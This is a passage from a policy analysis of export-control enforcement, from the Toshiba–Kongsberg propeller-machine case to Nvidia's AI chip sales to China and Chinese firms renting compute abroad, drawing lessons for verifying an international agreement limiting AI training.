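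American officials also gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The machines began work between late 1983 and late 1984. Toshiba's investigators reported that its employees had seen propeller-milling machines by the French firm Forest Line already installed when they arrived in 1983. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, an American government source replied that the submarines started to become quieter only after Toshiba's equipment was installed. Even if the timing fits, it is weak evidence that the machines made the submarines quieter, because the Soviet Union was improving its submarines in other ways during the same years. Wrubel notes that American officials also changed their minds about which machines mattered, and came to think that the five-axis machines had made submarine propellers and the larger nine-axis ones had made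 propellers for aircraft carriers.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Toshiba was fighting an import ban, and the CIA analyst writes that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines, so the large damage figures deserve some suspicion. But the dispute matters less for judging CoCom, because if French machines had already given the Soviet Union what it needed, CoCom's limit had failed earlier and in another country.

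Norwegian police found good evidence of earlier failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* summarises their October 1987 report, in which they traced 140 Kongsberg controllers that had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most had gone first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own machines and exported those machines. The police also gave the United States information suggesting that American companies might have broken the rules.

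### The reforms and their effect

Japan amended its law within six months of the newspaper story. From September 1987, the maximum prison sentence rose from three years to five, the time limit for prosecution became five years, and MITI could ban an offender from trading for three years instead of one. A three-year ban costing three times as much as the one-year ban would have deterred Toshiba Machine if the chance of detection was above about 9 percent. Norway proposed a ten-year limit on prosecution, up to five years in prison, and penalties for companies and accomplices as well as for the person who signed the form.

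The larger change was probably in how governments checked exports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988 that MITI had raised its licensing staff from 40 to 62 and would raise it to 103 that year. Officials now screened applications three times, the last at a weekly council of senior staff. Exporters had to submit the original contract and set up an internal compliance programme. Toshiba Corporation, whose programme MITI promoted as a model, required its 300 or more subsidiaries to get the parent's approval before selling strategic goods. Norway added four licensing officials to its existing six.

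Japanese exports to the Soviet Union fell by about 20 percent, and hardly any machinery went there in the second half of 1987. This shows that companies were frightened, but not that they obeyed the law. Some manufacturers gave up lawful business too, and a trade official from Eastern Europe complained that they would not even meet him. Compliance programmes varied widely. At Nissho Iwai, one of the largest trading companies, the programme was a committee of department heads that met occasionally when a salesman asked it to review a deal.

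In August 1987 the CIA also told other agencies that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been transferring microelectronics to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan promised a full investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing. Officials in Washington argued over the evidence for months, and one of them told the analyst that Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, had left a briefing unconvinced. Governments that use intelligence to police an AI agreement should expect the same difficulty, because evidence that persuades an agency may not persuade the rest of its own government and is even less likely to persuade a foreign court.

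### Where the controls failed

Both companies needed a licence, and both governments could have refused one. But MITI relied on the seller's description of the machine, so it didn't know what it was licensing. An engineer who inspected the machine before it was shipped, or at the factory in Leningrad, could have found that the description was false. A regulator that licensed AI training runs on the basis of a lab's own declaration would have the same problem, and it would have no shipment to inspect.

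MITI's main job was to promote exports, which may explain why it didn't look harder. In 1988 an American source told the Monitor that Japan needed security agencies that would fight the commercial ones over each decision, as they did in Washington. The reforms gave Japan's Foreign Ministry the right to be consulted, but MITI still chose which cases to send it.

The Kongsberg case shows that a state does not always control what it owns. The Norwegian government was bound by the same promise as Japan and owned the company outright, yet Kongsberg's export staff still lied to the trade ministry. King's College London adds that the company's ties to the state made investigators reluctant to investigate further. If so, those ties protected the company instead of restraining it, which is a reason not to assume that a party-state's links to its firms make them obedient.

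CoCom's reach was also poor. Controlled goods reached the Soviet bloc through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were not members, and the Norwegian findings suggest that CoCom could not rely on its members either. For these machines, the controls were little more effective than the weakest country's enforcement. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that one or two machines could make enough propellers to matter, and that the Soviet Union did not have to learn to copy them.

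Japan's firms and officials acted in 1987 mainly because the United States was angry. The choice was easy because the United States accounted for about 38 percent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 percent. An American official said that his government was waiting to see whether Japan's new strictness would last. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended. The United States and China can threaten each other's trade, but neither relies on the other for its defence, as Japan did on the United States. Each would therefore have more reason than Japan had to hold out when the other accused one of its firms.

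## Nvidia's chip sales to China

At the end of 2026, American rules allow Nvidia to sell some powerful AI chips to China, but the company has stopped shipping them. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the chips that train leading AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of Nvidia's older chips needed no further restrictions.

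Nvidia was in a political crisis. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive the week before, after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The board brought Huang back on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Meanwhile, the US government had issued a new rule, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

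The United States has tightened and eased its limits on chip exports to China several times since 2022. Nvidia responded lawfully, by redesigning chips to fit the limits and by lobbying to change them. Other people smuggled its chips into China. A government would need a different remedy for each of these three practices, though critics of the company often conflate them.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

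In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately and without public rulemaking. Nvidia then needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. In October the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule for chips that reached both a threshold for calculating speed and a threshold for how fast they exchange data with other chips.

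Total processing performance (TPP) measures calculating speed. It is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit is 4,800. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia's sales sheets give twice that figure because they include a shortcut that BIS does not count.) The later H200 calculates at the same speed but has more and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia built for China, performs 148 trillion such operations a second.

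H100 or H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

An H100 or H200 has 3.3 times the permitted total processing performance (TPP), and an H20 has about half of it. TPP is the same whether it is calculated with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because these chips perform twice as many operations when the bit length is halved.

| Chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rule in force at its launch in China |
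|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Launched before the controls; reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on links |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Below the 2022 limit on links |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits on TPP |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could comply by getting under one of them, which it did by slowing the links between chips. The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the chips they replaced, and good engineers can partly work around slower links. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which impressed many American researchers, on 2,048 H800s.

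In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, which put the A800 and H800 under control. It also began counting a chip's performance density, its TPP divided by its area, so that companies could not avoid the TPP limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. A chip with the H20's performance density would have come under control at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP 1.3 percent below that. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed does not count toward TPP, but it matters a great deal when a model is generating text, so the H20 was better at running models than its TPP suggests.

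Toshiba Machine had lied about what it was selling, whereas anyone could read the H20's specifications. A company that builds to a published limit is obeying it, and BIS could presumably have set the limit lower. But the A800 came out about a month after the 2022 rule, and BIS took a year to respond. An AI agreement that banned training runs above a fixed amount of computation would probably have the same problem. Developers would plan runs just under the limit and work on whatever the rule didn't count, such as better data or more computation after training. The regulator would need the power to change the rule quickly, which would be hard under a treaty that required every party's consent.

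Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* in August 2026 that Nvidia planned small shipments of another chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year, and that several customers had already ordered it.

### From a ban to a fee

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 chip now needed a licence too. Nvidia stopped shipping it and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later. Huang had met Trump at the White House a few days before the reversal.

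In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The government raised its share to 25 percent for this chip and collected it through an import tariff instead. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government had them pass through the United States on their way to China.

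BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing of the chips in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese buyer. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 is well under that limit, and AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, is under it by less than 1 percent. The government seems to have set the limit to fit chips that were already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to comply with existing limits.

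It is hard to establish how much of this was due to Huang. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the January decision followed months of lobbying by him, but also a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tied the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Huang's and Beijing's requests overlapped, and the administration had its own reasons to agree because it wanted a trade deal.

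By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. The Defense Department has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. BIS responds that the January rule added significant security requirements and that it has kept Congress informed.

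Other parts of the government wanted the opposite. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for such chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would give Congress a veto over exports and write into law the performance limits under which the H20 had once shipped freely, according to Tom's Hardware. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post complaining that it would handicap the President's ability to position the United States against China.

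In November the split reached the cabinet, when Bessent said publicly that he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. In the press release announcing the new rule on foreign data centres, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that other departments wrote their rules. A foreign government that negotiated a limit with the Treasury would have good reason to ask whether the office that grants the licences agreed.

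### Smuggling

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A few weeks earlier, federal prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over exports that included about 400 A100s.

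Estimates of the whole trade are much larger. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. On those assumptions, China could have received about as many restricted chips without licences as BIS approved for export.

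Nanos and colleagues sell their data to investors and rely partly on private sources that outsiders cannot check. Their public evidence is a gap in the trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia appears in only China's figures for this trade. The category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues estimate the 2026 trade at no less than about $11 billion. That would be about 220,000 chips if a server costs $400,000 and holds eight.

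Huang had long played down the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. He told Congress that Megaspeed did not divert chips there, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December 2026 he conceded to a House committee that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). A Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it. The House committee's Republican chairman said that Huang had "recanted" and accused him of wilful blindness, according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026).

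No public evidence shows that Nvidia sold chips illegally, and Trump said the attorney general had found no unlawful conduct by Huang. But a seller earns the same on a chip whether or not the buyer later passes it on, so it has little commercial reason to ask whether the buyer will. Many of Kongsberg's controllers had likewise reached the Soviet Union through intermediaries. Like Toshiba after its scandal, Nvidia reorganised its compliance work. It set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its compliance teams began reporting directly to the interim chief executive, according to *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026).

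The chip controls can still limit China's total supply of chips despite some smuggling, but several hundred thousand smuggled chips a year would supply a large part of what Chinese developers need to train frontier models. Estimates vary too widely to show whether smuggling has reached that scale, and the American government has not published one.

### Whether the sales help the United States

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China denies customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and keeps Chinese developers on American technology, because developers who write software for its chips find it hard to switch. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis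 News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The company adds that Chinese revenue pays for research. In the year to January 2025 it made $17 billion of sales in China, 13 percent of its total, and spent about $13 billion on research and development.

The critics reply that China will use the chips to catch up. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that if Nvidia sold freely to China, the Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI. After a classified briefing in April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, and complained of smuggling and remote access. Mast also wants assurance that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military. His committee has advanced a second bill, the Chip Security Act, which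 would tighten safeguards against diversion.

The argument from research revenue looks weak while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Kress told investors that demand for newer chips would keep the November rule from reducing total revenue, although the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales next year. If she is right, the chips that Nvidia does not sell to China will go to other customers.

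The argument about dependence is harder to judge. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing turned most of the chips away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains this as a choice to build demand for China's own chip industry. That counts against Nvidia, because its willingness to sell will not keep China dependent if Beijing is determined to become independent. American controls probably hastened an existing plan, since China had set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first control. This weakens any reply from Nvidia that the controls created Beijing's determination.

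### Beijing's instructions to Chinese buyers

Beijing began resisting the H20 soon after it returned. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. In September, according to press reports, the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Slow American licensing accounts for some of the fall, but Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

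The H200 met the same resistance. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries, which it approved case by case. It required them to keep most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy, understood to be up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each.

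Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter to October. Either the reported number of chips is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold.

The companies obeyed, at least where Beijing could see them. They plainly wanted the chips, since Nvidia and AMD had sought permission to sell 3.4 million to them and other buyers with Chinese ties. They went without most of these while American competitors bought newer ones. This is fairly strong evidence that Beijing can stop its largest firms from doing something profitable, and it is consistent with the trade war, when Beijing was better at stopping purchases than at increasing them.

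This was an easy test, however. Customs officers can hold chips at the border even if the buyer objects, but they can't stop a training run that way. Chinese chipmakers also gained from the policy, whereas a limit on AI models would benefit few in China. And Beijing restricted one source of computing power without trying to reduce the total. It let companies use H200s abroad, and every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China, according to Technopolis News. The trade gap that Nanos and colleagues describe comes from Chinese customs records. If those servers do contain restricted chips, Chinese officials recorded the servers on arrival and let them in.

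Most of these instructions became known abroad through press leaks. That would be a problem in an AI agreement, because a foreign government that learns of an order through a leak may not learn when officials withdraw it.

### What a rival can infer about American staying power

A rival government can reasonably conclude that an American control based on licensing policy may not last. The H20 requirement lasted three months. The administration had justified it as a national security measure and then accepted 15 percent of the revenue, which suggests that it might also give up other objections for money. The chief executive of one company could put his case to the President in person, and he returned to his job after the President called for it. In December, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO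 Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A negotiator in Beijing might ask the same about any limit that American AI companies disliked.

The United States has kept some of its chip controls despite pressure to lift them. Nvidia has lobbied for years but still may not sell its best chips to China. By the time Trump allowed H200 sales there, Nvidia was already selling a newer generation. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

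The United States had imposed the controls unilaterally to hold China back, and China wanted them gone, so easing them broke no promise to China. If Washington relaxed an agreed limit on AI, however, Beijing could relax its own, which might make an American president more reluctant to give in to companies. But the companies would also push much harder, because their main business would be at stake, rather than the 13 percent of sales that was at stake for Nvidia. Nvidia's case cannot show which effect would be stronger.

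The H20 case shows that the government can make a very large company stop at once. Nvidia ceased shipments after receiving a letter, at a cost of billions of dollars, and did not go to court. A rival should worry less that Nvidia would defy an order than that a president would withdraw it, which Putnam would call voluntary defection. The smuggling is closer to involuntary defection, since traders kept moving chips that Washington wanted to keep out of China. Congress could reduce the risk of a presidential reversal by passing the bill that Mast's committee approved, because a president could not then lift the limits by changing a licensing policy. Reducing smuggling would require more inspectors and cooperation from the countries the chips pass through.

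## AI firms' use of data centres abroad

Chinese companies do some of their AI training abroad, on Nvidia chips the United States does not let them buy. China can send inspectors into any data centre at home, but it has no right to inspect one in Malaysia. If Beijing promised to limit training, it would also have to control what its companies did on rented chips abroad. The United States could face a similar problem, because American AI companies plan to use very large data centres in the Gulf.

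### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The largest project with a published chip count is for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal story that ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani will own and operate the chips, at a cost of around $2.5 billion. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it is not clear who is paying for the rest.

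Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a smaller case in Indonesia, where the Shanghai start-up INF Tech has remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that a B200 calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

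| Chinese company | Provider of the chips | Blackwell chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia (planned in March 2026) | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| ByteDance | A data centre in Indonesia (under consideration) | over 7,000 | 17,500 |
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 |

Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia too, but gives no chip numbers for them.

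Renting chips like this was legal until November 2026. A Chinese company could rent the same chips inside the United States, though Tan thinks most prefer other countries, where American agencies have less power to collect intelligence on them. But since November 2023 any subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, wherever it operates, and BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This is probably why Aolani, not ByteDance, will own the chips in Malaysia.

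### Why renting did not count as an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls do not cover a company that provides computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The customer gets the results of a calculation without the chip being moved.

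BIS could still have required foreign data centres to turn away Chinese customers as a condition of their chip licences. Tan says that it had not used this power, and suggests some reasons. Chinese customers bring American companies revenue, and their use of American clouds may let intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. The United States could also keep the option of cutting off access as a threat, which it can carry out only once.

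The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped most countries' imports of AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. A country could raise its cap by up to 100 percent by adopting American chip controls, and cloud companies that the US government had vetted could bring in more. Malaysia was among the capped countries, and ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would have used up nearly all of even a doubled cap. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a parent company in certain countries wanted to train a powerful model. In May 2025, amid complaints from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which it formally withdrew in November 2026.

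Members of Congress have tried to change the definition of an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to a chip as it controls shipments, whether the chip is abroad or in the United States, and penalise cloud companies that break its rules. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and the House passed a revised one in January 2026. The bill still seems to be waiting in the Senate, since a Korean news report from 12 November mentions only the House vote (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to (Prokerala, 2026, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*).

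### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted before the Senate did. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP (the measure of calculating speed in the chip rules) above 12 million, which in H100s is:

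12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That threshold is about 300 B200 chips. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is more than seven times that size and ByteDance's in Malaysia more than a hundred times, so both are too large to be exempt from the rule.

A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so it could let much of the business continue. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. The firm considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

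The rule counts together the chips in data centres that work as one system, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent several hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. Chips spread out in this way would be of little use for a large training run, in which they have to exchange data constantly, but good enough for running a finished model. BIS also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of social media companies. ByteDance has some of the largest in the world, so its suppliers would have to find out which of its chips were being used to recommend videos and which to train a model. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor their customers' work, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so.

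The rule seems not to cover chips inside the United States. It still applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, and an American cloud company that buys a chip and keeps it at home does neither. If foreign data centres start refusing Chinese customers, some of those customers may try American ones, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

### How much of China's compute is abroad

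The best recent figures suggest that Chinese companies do a lot of their work abroad, which limits how far Beijing could keep a promise by controlling only its own territory. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that these companies had the use of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100), of which they rented about 1.03 million, or a little over a third, remotely. Its range for the rented part runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million. With about 1.8 million more inside China, the rented share would be somewhere between a quarter and a half.

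Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million, but that estimate does not show how much of the total companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range for the amount rented, from 670,000 to 9 million, and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom. Even 670,000 would be nearly a quarter of the total.

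All of these estimates are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish the figures. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. The four deals in the table come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate, and some of those chips were only planned. The biggest uncertainty in the rest concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk also scaled up its total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

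Other statistics understate the problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would count as Aolani's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, but those records cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

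The rented share may matter even more for frontier training than for AI work in general, because the chips abroad are newer than most of those in China. Engineers in Beijing can start and supervise a training run from far away, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly been doing so. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips abroad are suitable for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. A reader of the article disagreed and seems right, because the delay that matters is between the chips themselves, which sit in the same data centre.

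### American data centres abroad

The problem is smaller for the United States at present, since Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone there. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts at three sites in Saudi Arabia. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would power between 2.5 and 3.6 million chips, though developers may never build all the announced capacity.

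G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle agreed in 2025 to operate a 1-gigawatt part of it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or their equivalent, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion.

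American cloud companies are also investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan. The November rule's exception for American-owned buyers gives them an advantage there over local competitors. To qualify, the American companies must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and they would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

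These conditions are meant to keep chips away from China, and they do not limit what an American lab may train. To keep a promise to limit training, the US government would therefore need a law that applied to American companies wherever they worked. Congress could pass one, just as American sanctions on Iran already bind foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. A law on training could stop OpenAI from training a model in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would still have the building and any chips it owned, and Washington's main threat against G42 would be to withhold new chips.

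### Ways to reach a company abroad

The evidence so far suggests that controlling the supply of chips gives a government the most power over work done abroad, but only the United States can use this power. BIS's rule affected Malaysian data centres before it was published. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes banking executives who said on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects there had stalled. Lenders had reason to worry because DayOne, a Singapore company with data centres in Johor, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes to be ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Meanwhile, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure chips abroad before the rule came in. Chips that are already running will keep running, so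 a cut-off takes full effect only as they become obsolete.

American chip controls might help Beijing keep its word under an agreement. If a Chinese company moved a forbidden training run to Malaysia, Washington could deny the company's supplier more chips. American tariffs in 1987 similarly supplied the penalty that Japan's trade ministry lacked. Beijing would probably dislike relying on this, and it would work only as long as Chinese companies preferred American chips.

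Both governments can pressure a parent company at home. Beijing did so when it had ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their H200 chips outside the mainland, but this was easy to obey because the companies could still use them. Beijing is not yet known to have ordered a company to stop a training run abroad.

China's written rules would cover only part of such an order. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a company trains in Johor and offers only in Jakarta. Its data laws restrict what companies may send abroad, including important data and large amounts of personal information. The same reader of ChinaTalk thought these limits were a bigger obstacle to training overseas than distance. Export rules can also stop a company from taking certain algorithms out of the country. Beyond the written law, the party can pressure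 executives who live in China, and Beijing unwound the sale of Manus, a start-up that had already moved to Singapore. But Beijing would first have to know about the training run. A billion dollars in rental bills should show up in the parent company's accounts, even if the bills do not show what the chips were used for.

Host countries have full legal authority over the data centre buildings, but Malaysia's experience suggests that they may not be able to use it well. Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the country intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components. If each server cost $400,000, the shipment contained about 30.

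Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had to ask Washington which companies were importing Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the American rules (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, his government was waiting for official word of the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved data centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It is considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. That gives Malaysia a reason to try harder, but it would still lack the records it needs to enforce the rules.

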